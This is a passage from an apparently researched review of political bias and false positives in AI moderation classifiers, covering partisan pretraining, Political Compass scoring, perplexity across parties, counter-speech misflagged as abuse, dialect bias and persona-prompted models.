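The accuracy gaps between left and right are small, from 0.3 to 1.6 points, and mostly run in the direction that Feng and colleagues describe. The classifiers pretrained on right-leaning text missed fewer hateful texts than the left-leaning ones did for seven of the ten groups, including Black people, Muslims and Jews, but they lost accuracy because more of the texts they flagged were not hateful. For white people the pattern reverses, with the left-leaning classifiers catching slightly more of the hate but raising more false alarms. The result for Christians fits the paper's account best, since right-leaning text cut the share of missed hate from 26% to 19% with only a small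 rise in false alarms.

A gap of a point or two in accuracy can also hide a bigger relative change in one kind of error. On the test data for Black people, the model pretrained on left news was 89.9% accurate and the one pretrained on right Reddit was 88.0% accurate. The published figures imply that about 30% of the texts in that set were hateful, which puts the false positive rate at about 8% for the left news model and 12% for the right Reddit model. The right Reddit model would therefore be about 50% more likely to flag a harmless post in that set.

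Political leaning does not explain all the differences in accuracy. On hate against men, the classifier pretrained on right-leaning news was the most accurate of the four (86.9%), and the one pretrained on right-leaning Reddit text was the least accurate (83.7%). This 3.2-point gap between two classifiers on the same political side is larger than any left–right accuracy gap in the table. It may reflect how the forums write about men, or it may be noise, since the group results don't include a measure of variation between training runs.

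### Errors by news source

Feng and colleagues report that misinformation classifiers pretrained on left-leaning text were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and that right-leaning text had the opposite effect. They give accuracy for ten outlets, but some of these figures are based on few items. The four scores for *National Review* are all either 96.30% or 92.59%, which correspond to 26 and 25 correct answers out of 27. The same calculation for all ten outlets gives 607 items from the left-leaning ones (*HuffPost*, *The New York Times*, CNN, NPR and *The Guardian*) and 222 from the right-leaning ones (Fox News, the *Washington Examiner*, Breitbart, *The Washington Times* and *National Review*).

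| Extra pretraining text | Errors on 607 items from left-leaning outlets | Errors on 222 items from right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Left news | 76 (12.5%) | 19 (8.6%) |
| Left Reddit | 83 (13.7%) | 23 (10.4%) |
| Right news | 69 (11.4%) | 27 (12.2%) |
| Right Reddit | 70 (11.5%) | 21 (9.5%) |

Taken together, the classifiers did slightly better on outlets from the opposite side. Pretraining on right-leaning text lowered the error rate on left-leaning outlets by 1.6 points and raised it on right-leaning outlets by 1.4. The second difference is six errors in 444 judgments. Results for individual outlets are even weaker evidence. On the *Washington Examiner*, the difference between a score of 96% and one of 86% is three items. On Breitbart, the left Reddit classifier made nine errors in 46, more than any other classifier, although by the paper's account it should have been among the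 strictest on a right-wing site.

The paper illustrates the pattern with individual texts. Both right-leaning classifiers did not flag a post complaining of "race mixing" with Asians, while the other three did. Both right-leaning classifiers also accepted as true a passage labelled fake in which Donald Trump said that crime was reaching record levels. The two left-leaning classifiers made the same mistake with a passage in which Bernie Sanders compared water prices in Flint, Michigan, with those in Vermont. Feng and colleagues chose these examples because the classifiers disagreed on them, so the examples don't show how often such disagreements occur.

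Neither breakdown separates dissenters from anyone else. The hate speech data record the target of each text but not its author. The misinformation data record the outlet, so a minister's statement and an opposition leader's reply would be grouped together if CNN carried both. The experiment shows that pretraining text can shift errors between targets and, less certainly, between sources. It does not show whether partisan text makes a classifier more likely to flag text by critics of a government.

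Feng and colleagues also combined the partisan classifiers into an ensemble, which scored higher than any one of them.

### How researchers measure a model's leaning

To trace political bias from pretraining data through language models to classification, Feng and colleagues needed a measure of a model's politics. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed". A person answers each on a four-step scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The test converts the answers into an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian, both from −10 to 10.

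Because RoBERTa predicts missing words and cannot write answers to a questionnaire, the researchers showed it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and took its ten most probable words for the blank. They separately added up the probabilities of approving words, such as "agree" and "endorse", and disapproving words, such as "oppose". The larger total determined whether the answer counted as agreement or disagreement, and a lead of more than 0.3 made it a strong one. Models that generate text wrote a reply to each statement, and a separate stance classifier judged whether the reply agreed with the statement. In a check of 110 replies, the classifier was right on 97% of the 80 that took a clear position.

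By this measure, left-leaning text generally moved models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. Left-leaning Reddit text caused the largest shift, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small, and longer training on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes. When the researchers split each collection at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, the later text usually left models further from the centre than the earlier text did.

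### Objections to the compass

The leaning scores are much less reliable than the classification results. Feng and colleagues reworded prompts and statements for four models and found the answers only moderately stable. They also acknowledge criticism of the test's vague statements and unclear scoring. The test's scoring formula is secret, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 sets of random answers and worked out the formula from the scores. Their reconstruction predicts new scores almost perfectly.

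Eighteen statements affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one affects neither. Economic statements carry more weight to make up for their smaller number. Moving from one end of the answer scale to the other on an economic statement shifts the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same move on a social statement shifts the social score by 0.47. As a result, chance affects the economic score more. Random answers average zero on both axes, but the standard deviation of a single attempt is about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social one.

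A score near the centre could come from a moderate or from a model that isn't responding to the statements at all. In every condition, the smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested scored as a model would if it ignored the content of the statements, so it would be a mistake to call it centrist. Other response patterns produce a false leaning. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree" in the usual order, would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which would look markedly authoritarian.

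To see how much the way a question is asked affects the answer, the researchers ran eight open models through 300 versions of the test each, and repeated this at different numerical precisions and with different political personas. The versions varied the language (14 in all), the introduction, the wording of the instructions, the order of the options and whether the answers were letters or numbers. Most models leaned libertarian-left on average, but instructions, language and answer format all shifted the scores considerably, so a study that uses only one version may report a position that would change under another. Scores also shifted when a model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option. In the researchers' hate speech tests, political personas had modest effects compared with model size and the group targeted.

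Some of these objections do not apply to a fill-in-the-blank test, which has no answer letters or option order. But if extra pretraining makes a model more likely to write "agree" after any statement, its score changes even though it has acquired no opinion. Strongly disagreeing with every statement gives a social score of +4.36, and RoBERTa started at 2.97, so part of the six-point shift could come from a change in the model's general tendency to agree. Pairing each statement with its negation would help distinguish this tendency from an opinion.

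This criticism does not undermine the classification experiment, because Feng and colleagues grouped the classifiers by their pretraining text, not by their political compass scores. But it weakens the explanation that the errors changed because the model had adopted a political position. Changed word associations could produce the same errors in a model with no consistent position.

### Which parties' texts are unfamiliar

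Another way to look for politics in pretraining avoids questionnaires. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, compared the probabilities that models give to the words of different parties. Their best-known measure is perplexity. For a text $t$ of $L$ tokens to which the model gives probability $P(t)$,

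$$\text{PPL}(t) = 2^{-\frac{1}{L}\log_2 P(t)}$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the pretraining data tends to have low perplexity.

They tested five models, each in a base version, which had only been pretrained, and a version tuned to follow instructions. The texts were party programmes, national parliamentary debates and European Parliament proceedings, in 37 languages altogether. For the programmes, they matched the parties' texts by length and ranked five party families in each of ten languages, giving four points to the family whose texts the model predicted best and none to the worst. Equal treatment would give every family an average of 2.0. Social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3 in every model, and nationalist and radical-right parties between 0.4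 and 0.8.

The Portuguese results show how large the differences between parties are. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, needed an average of 117 bits to encode a passage from the Socialist Party's programme and 141 for one from Chega, a far-right party. In parliamentary speeches, the Socialists had the lowest figure of any party, at 521 bits. Chega's was 592, slightly below those of the left-wing Livre (598) and the conservative CDS (596).

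Perplexity also does not rise or fall steadily from left to right across the European Parliament's groups. With the same model, it was lowest for the two big mainstream groups, the Socialists (17.7) and the centre-right European People's Party (17.8). It was highest for members outside any group (21.7), but the Greens were close behind at 21.0, and Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a group on the Eurosceptic right, had only 17.9. Lerner and Yvon read this as an advantage for the traditional parties over most of the smaller ones. These results are more relevant to dissent than a comparison of news outlets, because the data identify the speakers, some of whom belong to political minorities.

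Instruction tuning had little effect on the differences in perplexity between the European groups. The perplexities of a model's base and tuned versions correlated at 0.97 or higher across the groups, which suggests that the differences come from pretraining. Models also tended to translate a group's speeches less well when those speeches had higher perplexity.

This study did not include a classification task, so it reports no false positive or false negative rates. A model might represent unfamiliar text less well and therefore mislabel it more often, but the errors could go in either direction. A classifier might flag strange wording as suspicious, or fail to recognise an insult it had rarely seen. Perplexity also depends on names, topics and style, not only on opinions. The study used formal political texts, which differ considerably from the posts that moderation systems handle. To test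 the link between perplexity and errors, researchers could take posts that annotators agree are harmless and check whether classifiers flag the higher-perplexity ones more often.

### A partisan direction inside Llama

Lerner and Yvon measured a model's outputs, while Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, examined the internal vectors of a smaller model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The study used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. As the model reads a tweet, each of its 32 layers produces a vector of 4,096 numbers. Tam trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict the writer's party from each layer's vector. Such a probe finds a direction in the vector space along which Republican tweets tend to lie at one end and Democratic tweets at the other.

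The probe did little better than chance in the earliest layers but was reliable by layer 14. At layer 18 it reached an AUC of 0.945, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen Republican tweet as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. When Tam prompted the model to name the writer's party, it was right on only 64.4% of the tweets. AUC and accuracy are not directly comparable, but the parties' average probe scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the best cut-off would sort about 83% of the tweets correctly, still well above 64.4%. Tam concludes that the model holds more partisan information than its answers show. However, the probe had the advantage of learning from tweets with party labels, while the model answered without any training for the task.

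Tam then pushed the model's vectors along this direction while it completed 150 prompts. For "Medicare for All would", pushing left produced praise for comprehensive coverage, while pushing right produced the phrase "a nightmare for taxpayers" in an invented quotation attributed to a Republican congressman. Completions about which car to buy or how to power a home hardly changed. Removing the direction did not reliably make the output neutral, so the direction probably does not contain everything partisan in the model.

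These interventions show that the direction affects what Llama writes, but Tam did not test whether it also affects how Llama labels posts as toxic or false. A classifier can encode a writer's party without using that information to detect abuse. The same method could test this in Llama by pushing the vectors of harmless political posts toward one party and then the other, and counting how many toxicity labels change. The result still wouldn't show where the direction came from, since Tam studied only the instruction-tuned version, and either pretraining or the later tuning could have created it.

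## Why criticism and counter-speech get flagged as abuse

Someone who objects to an insult often has to repeat it. For example, "Calling refugees vermin is a disgrace" is counter-speech (text that answers, reports or condemns abuse), but it contains the same insult as the post it answers. A classifier that treats "vermin" as a sign of abuse may flag both posts, even when the annotators agree on every label and the pretraining text has no political slant.

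### How a word becomes a shortcut

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 abusive posts and 9,000 harmless ones, and three words from the example above occur in them this often:

| Word | Abusive posts containing it | Harmless posts containing it | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| vermin | 100 (10%) | 45 (0.5%) | 20 |
| refugees | 40 (4%) | 90 (1%) | 4 |
| disgrace | 30 (3%) | 90 (1%) | 3 |

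Of the 145 posts with "vermin", 100 are abusive, so a classifier that knew only this word would do best to answer 0.69. A simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence starts from the overall odds of abuse, 1 to 9, and multiplies them by each ratio:

$$\text{odds of abuse} = \frac{1}{9} \times 20 \times 4 \times 3 \approx 26.7$$

The post's probability of being abusive is 0.96. Without "disgrace" it would be 0.90. The post uses the word to condemn an insult, but the word raises the probability because people also use it in abuse.

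A transformer can do better than this, since its vector for "vermin" also depends on the words "calling" and "disgrace" and could represent that the writer rejects the insult. But training does little to teach it this. If only five of the 10,000 posts condemn an insult, a classifier that gets all five wrong loses just 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. Researchers would call flagging posts for the insult alone a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on most of the training data but fails on cases that break the usual pattern.

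How researchers build datasets can strengthen the shortcut. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that dataset builders typically search for posts with words that often accompany abuse. They then often ask annotators whether the text contains hateful or disrespectful language. Counter-speech that quotes an insult does contain such language, so a careful annotator could label it hateful.

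Enough harmless examples of a word seem to weaken the shortcut. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, discuss a 2021 test in which four systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. The same systems recognised only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, those that members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves. They attribute this to training data that include plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

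Words that aren't insults can trigger false flags. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong flag by masking words and measuring the change in score. Names of groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim", were among the main contributors. On one dataset, the top five included "traitor" for OpenAI's service and "tax" for Google's. Both words are common in political criticism. The researchers also read 928 false positives to identify their causes. Counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9% of the recorded causes, depending on the service, and neutral statements that named a group for 6% to 27%. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a service flags counter-speech.

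### Using an insult and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. To test whether classifiers make this distinction, Gligorić and colleagues used hateful posts paired with replies by experts, and false claims paired with corrections by social media users and recruited writers. The longest run of words that a reply shared with the original post averaged 3.4 words. The table shows how often some of the classifiers flagged the replies and how often they missed the original posts.

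| Task | Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| | Perspective (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| | RoBERTa | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| | GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | RoBERTa | 97.9% | 5.1% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| | GPT-4 | 10.2% | 8.0% |

HateBERT flagged 24% of the replies and 22% of the hateful posts, so it did not distinguish between them. The RoBERTa misinformation classifier flagged nearly everything, so its 97.9% rate is weak evidence about corrections in particular. The hate speech rates are all multiples of 1/90, so GPT-4's 8.9% probably represents eight replies.

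The errors depended on the subject. GPT-4 flagged 12% of replies to hatred of Jews but less than 1% of replies to hatred of migrants. The corrections it wrongly flagged were more likely to contain "vaccine", "mRNA" or "DNA", and those it accepted were more likely to contain "fake" or "lies". Gligorić and colleagues conclude that a correction is less likely to be flagged if it disagrees forcefully. But "wrong" and "misinformation" were also more common in the flagged corrections, so the topic may matter more than the tone.

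Many of these corrections defended the position of health authorities, and some cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The experiment did not test dissenting texts, such as a scientist's argument for a minority view of a vaccine's risks, but the same shortcut could affect them too because they would use much of the same vocabulary.

GPT-4 flagged replies to hate speech more often when they contained quotation marks (28.6%) than when they did not (7.2%). The same was true of corrections (25.0% and 9.8%). The percentages imply that only seven replies and 20 corrections contained quotation marks, so the higher rates come from two misflagged replies and five misflagged corrections. The researchers suggest that people quote word for word when the original is especially severe, which would raise the score with or without quotation marks.

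They also asked the models directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the counter-speech where it got this question wrong and 4.5% where it got it right. That fits the idea that confusing mention with use causes false flags, but a confusing text could cause both mistakes. Changing the prompt gave better evidence. When the researchers explained the distinction, added some examples, and told GPT-4 to reason step by step, the share of replies wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. The share of harmful posts it caught fell by only about two percentage points in each task. GPT-4 could evidently draw the distinction much better than it did by default.

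Systems newer than GPT-4 still make these errors. Sabadin and colleagues tested guard models, which are language models trained to screen messages for harm, on HateCheck, a published suite of short test sentences. The smallest, a version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged counter-speech 64% to 66% of the time. For two larger guard models, they combine the results for all harmless sentences that resemble hate, including counter-speech, negated hate, harmless swearing and reclaimed slurs. In English, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of these and PolyGuard flagged 61%. They missed 9% and 1%, respectively, of the hateful sentences that contained no slurs or open insults.

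Developers built these guard models to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, so the test fell outside their intended use. All three researchers are also connected to a company that develops detectors of harmful behaviour, and they recommend detecting behaviour rather than words. Still, the test sentences were not hard for people. Individual annotators reached a balanced accuracy of 99% on the English ones, although the suite kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed.

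### Sexist and anti-sexist tweets about British politicians

Unlike most replies written for a counter-speech dataset, ordinary political posts often don't make their purpose clear. In *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, Dutta and Banducci (2025) collected tweets from 2022 about women in the UK Parliament, focusing on the days around particular news events. Annotators labelled 112 of the 1,343 tweets sexist, 108 anti-sexist and 1,123 neither. They counted a tweet as anti-sexist if it challenged sexism or argued for equality between the sexes.

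The researchers then had five open language models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, choose among the same three labels. They tried four prompts, ranging from a short one that assigned the model the role of an expert on British political discourse to detailed instructions with examples. For each model, the table shows the result from the prompt with the highest F1 score, averaged over the three classes. The last row is calculated from the label counts.

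| Model | Average F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53.6% | 82.0% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 51.1% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 32.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 18.5% | 56.1% |
| Always answering "neither" | 30.4% | 83.6% |

Mistral and Flan-T5 found some of the sexist and anti-sexist tweets, but they mislabeled so many other tweets that they were less accurate than a program that always answers "neither". With a different prompt, Mistral narrowly beat that program, with 84.4% accuracy. More instructions helped some models and hurt others.

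These averages do not show how often a model called an anti-sexist tweet sexist, the error that would penalise critics of sexism. Dutta and Banducci report that this happened frequently. In one example, a tweet said that many Conservatives were terrified of a politician and had "resorted to misogynist slurs", and a model labelled it sexist. A model also made the opposite error, labelling the sarcastic tweet "But she is the right gender" anti-sexist when its gold label was sexist.

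One annotator labelled each of the first 833 tweets, and three experts labelled each of the other 510. When the three split two to one, the researchers used the minority's label as the gold label, to preserve less common readings that majority voting would discard. If two experts called a tweet anti-sexist and the third called it neither, its gold label was "neither", and a model that agreed with the two experts was marked wrong. This makes some of the models' errors difficult to interpret.

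Event timing also affected the results. In April, *The Mail on Sunday* published a claim that Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy leader, crossed and uncrossed her legs in Parliament to distract the prime minister. The models overestimated the number of both sexist and anti-sexist tweets, especially that month, but their accuracy was lower in September and October, when the country changed prime minister twice. Dutta and Banducci argue that people who challenge abuse during a heated event adopt the same confrontational style as the abusers, and that hostile arguments about power also make tweets harder to classify. Models labelled a joke about a politician nicknamed "the Iron Weathercock" sometimes as sexist and sometimes as anti-sexist, though the annotators had labelled it neither.

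Part of the drop may have occurred because sexist and anti-sexist tweets together made up 23% of the April sample but only 9% of the October one. A model might correctly label half of these tweets and wrongly give one of those two labels to 15% of the remaining tweets in both months. About 50% of its sexist and anti-sexist labels would then be right in April and about 25% in October, even though its error rates had not changed. To show that heated language itself causes errors, researchers would need to compare error rates on tweets with the same gold label.

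### False flags without offensive words

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* shows that many false flags fall on comments without offensive words, so a platform that checked only posts containing such words would miss many errors. The researchers took comments that human annotators had considered harmless and divided them by whether they contained an insult, slur or swear word. They then asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether each comment was toxic. The percentages below are calculated from the counts they published.

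| Dataset | Flagged, with an offensive term | Flagged, without one | Share of false flags without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 73% | 7.9% | 26% |
| SBIC | 36% | 7.2% | 42% |
| Civil Comments | 49% | 5.6% | 70% |

An offensive term made a harmless comment five to nine times as likely to be flagged. Yet most of the wrongly flagged comments in Civil Comments contained no such term, because 95% of all harmless comments there had none. The share also depends on the prompt. When GPT-4o rated toxicity from 1 to 5 and only ratings of 4 or 5 counted as flags, the last column became 15%, 32% and 52%.

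This doesn't rule out word shortcuts in the remaining cases. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled which comments contained an offensive term, and it counted only openly toxic words. So a comment falsely flagged because of "Muslim" or "traitor" would normally be labeled as having no offensive term.

The researchers suspected that models associate some topics with toxicity. They took short comments that a model had wrongly flagged, along with harmless comments it had accepted, and prompted the same model to describe who might have written each one and in what situation. They then measured how much closer each description was to various topics than the comment itself was. In the wrongly flagged cases, the shifts toward politics, debate and conspiracy stood out. The descriptions may not reflect how the model reached its decisions, so the researchers also tested the effect of topic directly.

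They put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments from Civil Comments. The introduction attributed the comment to "someone" in a discussion about something, to a politician, or to a Democrat or a Republican in a discussion about politics. The table shows the percentage of comments that each model flagged.

| Introduction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
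| A politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| A Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| A Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

Every model flagged more comments when the introduction named a Republican than when it named a Democrat. The difference was eight comments for GPT-4, 39 for GPT-3.5 and 44 for Llama. These differences are small out of 5,000 comments, but they are evidence of bias by speaker. The comments were identical and only the supposed speaker changed, so differences in what the two parties' supporters say can't explain the results.

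### When the speaker's group changes the meaning

A reclaimed slur can express solidarity when a member of the group uses it and contempt when an outsider does. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* treats the speaker's group membership as essential context, but notes that researchers often can't establish it from a post. Even knowing it would not settle every case, since attitudes to reclaimed slurs vary within the communities that use them. A platform could write an exception for reclaimed slurs into a model's prompt, but *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate these slurs, says that researchers have hardly tested whether definitions in a prompt improve judgments of such context-dependent language.

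African American English raises a related problem, because words and grammar that are ordinary to its speakers may look hostile to others. Sabadin and colleagues summarise early findings from 2019. One study found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive, and another found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning its probable dialect, so some of the bias came from the labels.

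*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Toxic-BERT, a widely used fine-tuned classifier. The classifier gave 10,000 tweets in African American English an average toxicity score of 0.28, and 10,000 in Standard American English an average of 0.15. At any threshold between the extremes, it flagged more of the African American English tweets.

But Ghimire calculated the false positive rates as if all 20,000 tweets were harmless, although nobody had labelled them for toxicity. The average obscenity score was higher for tweets in African American English, at 0.19 against 0.08, so some of the gap could come from more frequent swearing, which the classifier may have scored as its training labels required. The dialect labels also came from another model. A fairer test would compare tweets that speakers of both dialects had judged harmless.

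### Which errors context could resolve

GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the comment "Yes you are." toxic. That reply is kind after "I'm not good enough for this job" and rude after "I'm not an idiot". A classifier that sees only the comment must score it the same both times, however large the model is. The previous comment in the thread would resolve this case, and it could also show that a phrase is a quotation when the writer has left out the quotation marks. Such cases are probably common, since the raters in Yue and Vance's study called far fewer replies toxic when they also saw the comment being answered.

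Showing the classifier the original abuse along with the reply does not guarantee a more accurate label, though. If the classifier relies on the word "vermin", the original abuse adds a second instance of that word. The model must also be trained or instructed which of the two comments to judge.

Information about the speaker could help a classifier interpret dialect and reclaimed slurs, but a platform would have to collect or guess users' race or sexuality, and users could lie about either. A user's earlier posts might help it recognise habitual sarcasm, but they might also introduce a new bias by leading it to treat the same criticism differently depending on the critic's past opinions.

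Intent is harder to establish, although platform rules depend on it. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* quotes a policy under which Instagram may allow users to share hate speech to challenge it, and asks them to make that intention clear. The review reports that Toxic-BERT flagged a joking threat to kill someone over unwashed dishes. It suggests that, before publishing a post, platforms could ask users why they are sharing it. Honest answers would help a classifier recognise counter-speech, but abusive users could claim the same purpose. Gligorić and colleagues likewise warn that people could present harassment as counter-speech to get it past a more lenient classifier.

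More context cannot settle a disagreement about what counts as abuse. For example, "Only vermin would call refugees vermin" condemns an insult but also uses it against someone else. Two annotators could know the thread, the writer and the writer's purpose and still label it differently.

When labeling misinformation, annotators can tell from the thread that a writer is correcting a false claim about vaccines, but they need outside evidence to judge whether a minority scientific opinion is true. That evidence may still be incomplete when the gold label is set.

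## Political bias in prompted language models used as classifiers

Because a prompted classifier has no labelled training examples, whoever writes its prompt makes choices that annotators would otherwise make through their labels. The definition of abuse is the most visible of these choices. The threshold is easier to overlook. A model that must answer "true" or "false" normally flags a text when "true" is the likelier answer. An instruction to watch for subtle abuse makes "true" likelier for every text, much as lowering a threshold would. A prompt can also give the model a role, such as an expert analyst or a supporter of some party. In a simplified picture, the role adds something to the log-odds that the model gives to the label "hateful":

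$$\log\frac{P(\text{hateful})}{P(\text{not hateful})} = a(x) + b(r,g)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the model's score for text $x$ without a role, and $b(r,g)$ is the amount that role $r$ adds when the text is about group $g$. The role only moves the threshold if $b$ is the same for every group, but if $b$ varies between groups, it also changes abuse of which groups gets flagged. This is political bias when the groups are political parties.

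### Choosing the personas

Civelli and colleagues tested such roles with PersonaHub, a collection of 200,000 short, machine-written descriptions of people. Six open models each answered the Political Compass Test as every persona. For each model, the researchers then picked 400 personas, 100 from each quadrant of the compass (authoritarian left, authoritarian right, libertarian left and libertarian right). Their selection score weighted distance from the centre at 60% and closeness to the quadrant's diagonal at 40%, so it favoured personas that were extreme on both axes. For a separate test on political abuse, they chose each model's 200 personas furthest to the economic left and 200 furthest to the right.

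A persona's position therefore comes from the model's own answers, and some descriptions have little to do with politics. One libertarian-left persona is a socialist who argues that free trade perpetuates inequality, but another is a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. Differences between quadrants may partly reflect age, occupation or other traits the descriptions share.

The classification prompt asked the model whether the persona would consider each text hate speech. It instructed the model to judge strictly from the persona's perspective and to reflect the persona's likely "values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level to hateful content". The experiment therefore measures the extent to which a model imitates a biased judge on request, and a model that ignored the persona would have failed to follow its instructions.

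### Similar accuracy, different flags

The first test used 10,000 texts from the same hate speech collection as Feng and colleagues' pretraining experiment. Adding personas hardly changed average accuracy. It went from 77.4% to 78.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 78.0% to 78.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 80.8% to 81.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. (Three other models judged memes, and there one small model lost more than six points.)

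The share of texts flagged varied more. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's results by quadrant. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision, recall and share flagged, which imply that about 2,180 of the 10,000 texts were hateful.

| Persona's quadrant | Accuracy | Texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 78.9% | 3,150 | 1,540 | 570 |
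| Authoritarian left | 78.1% | 3,470 | 1,740 | 450 |
| Libertarian right | 78.2% | 3,520 | 1,760 | 420 |
| Libertarian left | 77.9% | 3,670 | 1,850 | 360 |

Accuracy falls by one percentage point, or about 100 texts, from the top row to the bottom row. The drop is small because the libertarian-left personas flagged about 310 more harmless texts but missed about 210 fewer hateful ones. The false positive rate rose from about 20% to 24%, while the false negative rate fell from 26% to about 17%. A platform that checked only accuracy would see almost no difference between the personas, although the libertarian-left ones produced a fifth more wrong flags.

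In all three text models, personas from the libertarian-left quadrant flagged the most texts. The order of the other three quadrants was less consistent. With Qwen2.5, authoritarian-right personas flagged slightly more texts than authoritarian-left and libertarian-right personas.

### Abuse aimed at political groups

For the second test, Civelli and colleagues took 688 Reddit posts that annotators had labelled as hateful toward political groups. The table uses odds ratios to compare the shares that left and right personas flagged. The odds of a flag are the share of posts flagged divided by the share not flagged, and the odds ratio is the left personas' odds divided by the right personas' odds. A ratio above 1 means that left personas flagged more of the posts.

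| Target of the abuse | Llama 8B, odds ratio | Qwen 32B, odds ratio | Llama 70B, flagged by left | Llama 70B, flagged by right | Llama 70B, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 69.6% | 51.0% | 2.19 |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 68.8% | 55.0% | 1.78 |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 64.9% | 49.0% | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 61.2% | 41.4% | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 63.1% | 75.9% | 0.54 |
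| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 55.5% | 68.0% | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 53.9% | 61.6% | 0.73 |

Llama 8B flagged more abuse against every group, including conservatives, when given left-wing personas. This seems to mostly reflect a lower threshold for flagging. The two larger models flagged more abuse aimed at the persona's own side and less aimed at its opponents, whether the persona was left-wing or right-wing.

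Suppose a platform received 100 abusive posts about Democrats and 100 about Republicans. At Llama 70B's detection rates, the model would catch 120 of the 200 posts (60%) with a left persona and 117 (about 59%) with a right persona. Overall accuracy would be almost the same, but the model would miss 35 attacks on Democrats and 45 on Republicans with the left persona, compared with 51 and 32 with the right persona.

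Personas also disagreed far more about political abuse than about hate speech in general. With Llama 70B, Cohen's kappa on the general texts averaged 0.88 between personas with the same politics and 0.84 between personas with different politics. On the political posts, the averages were 0.58 and 0.41, and at least one persona disagreed with the others on 96% of these posts.

Civelli and colleagues suggest that the partisan effect grows with model size, though they note that Qwen and Llama differ in more than size. They also selected personas separately for each model, so the 70B Llama may have shown more partisanship than the smaller Llama partly because it was given different personas.

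Every post in this test was gold-labelled hateful, so the test could measure only missed abuse. It can't show whether a left persona would also flag fair criticism of Democrats, or a right persona fair criticism of Republicans. That error would matter most for dissenting text. Adding harmless posts about the same seven groups would show whether a persona is better at recognising attacks on its own side or just flags anything critical of it.

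### A study with smaller effects

Debevc and colleagues, who reconstructed the Political Compass scoring formula, also tested whether giving a model a political role changes its classifications. They used eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took texts from the hate speech collection that Civelli and colleagues used, but balanced them to include 666 hateful and 666 harmless texts for each of ten identity groups. The prompt named the group and asked whether the text was hate speech against it. Each model classified the texts without a role, as a centrist, and as a member of each of the four Political Compass quadrants, with 300 prompt variants in each condition.

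The roles had large effects on the questionnaire results. One moved Gemma 3 12B's economic score from −2.7 to +6.9, and another moved it to −7.4. They had much less effect on hate speech detection. The average probability of the "hate" label varied across political roles and across wordings of the role, with a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in each case. Differences between models and between target groups were much clearer. Without a role, the average AUC over the ten groups was 0.52 for the smallest Gemma model, barely better than chance, and about 0.69 for the largest. Averaged over the eight models, it was 0.57 for texts about women and 0.69 for texts about LGBTQ+ people.

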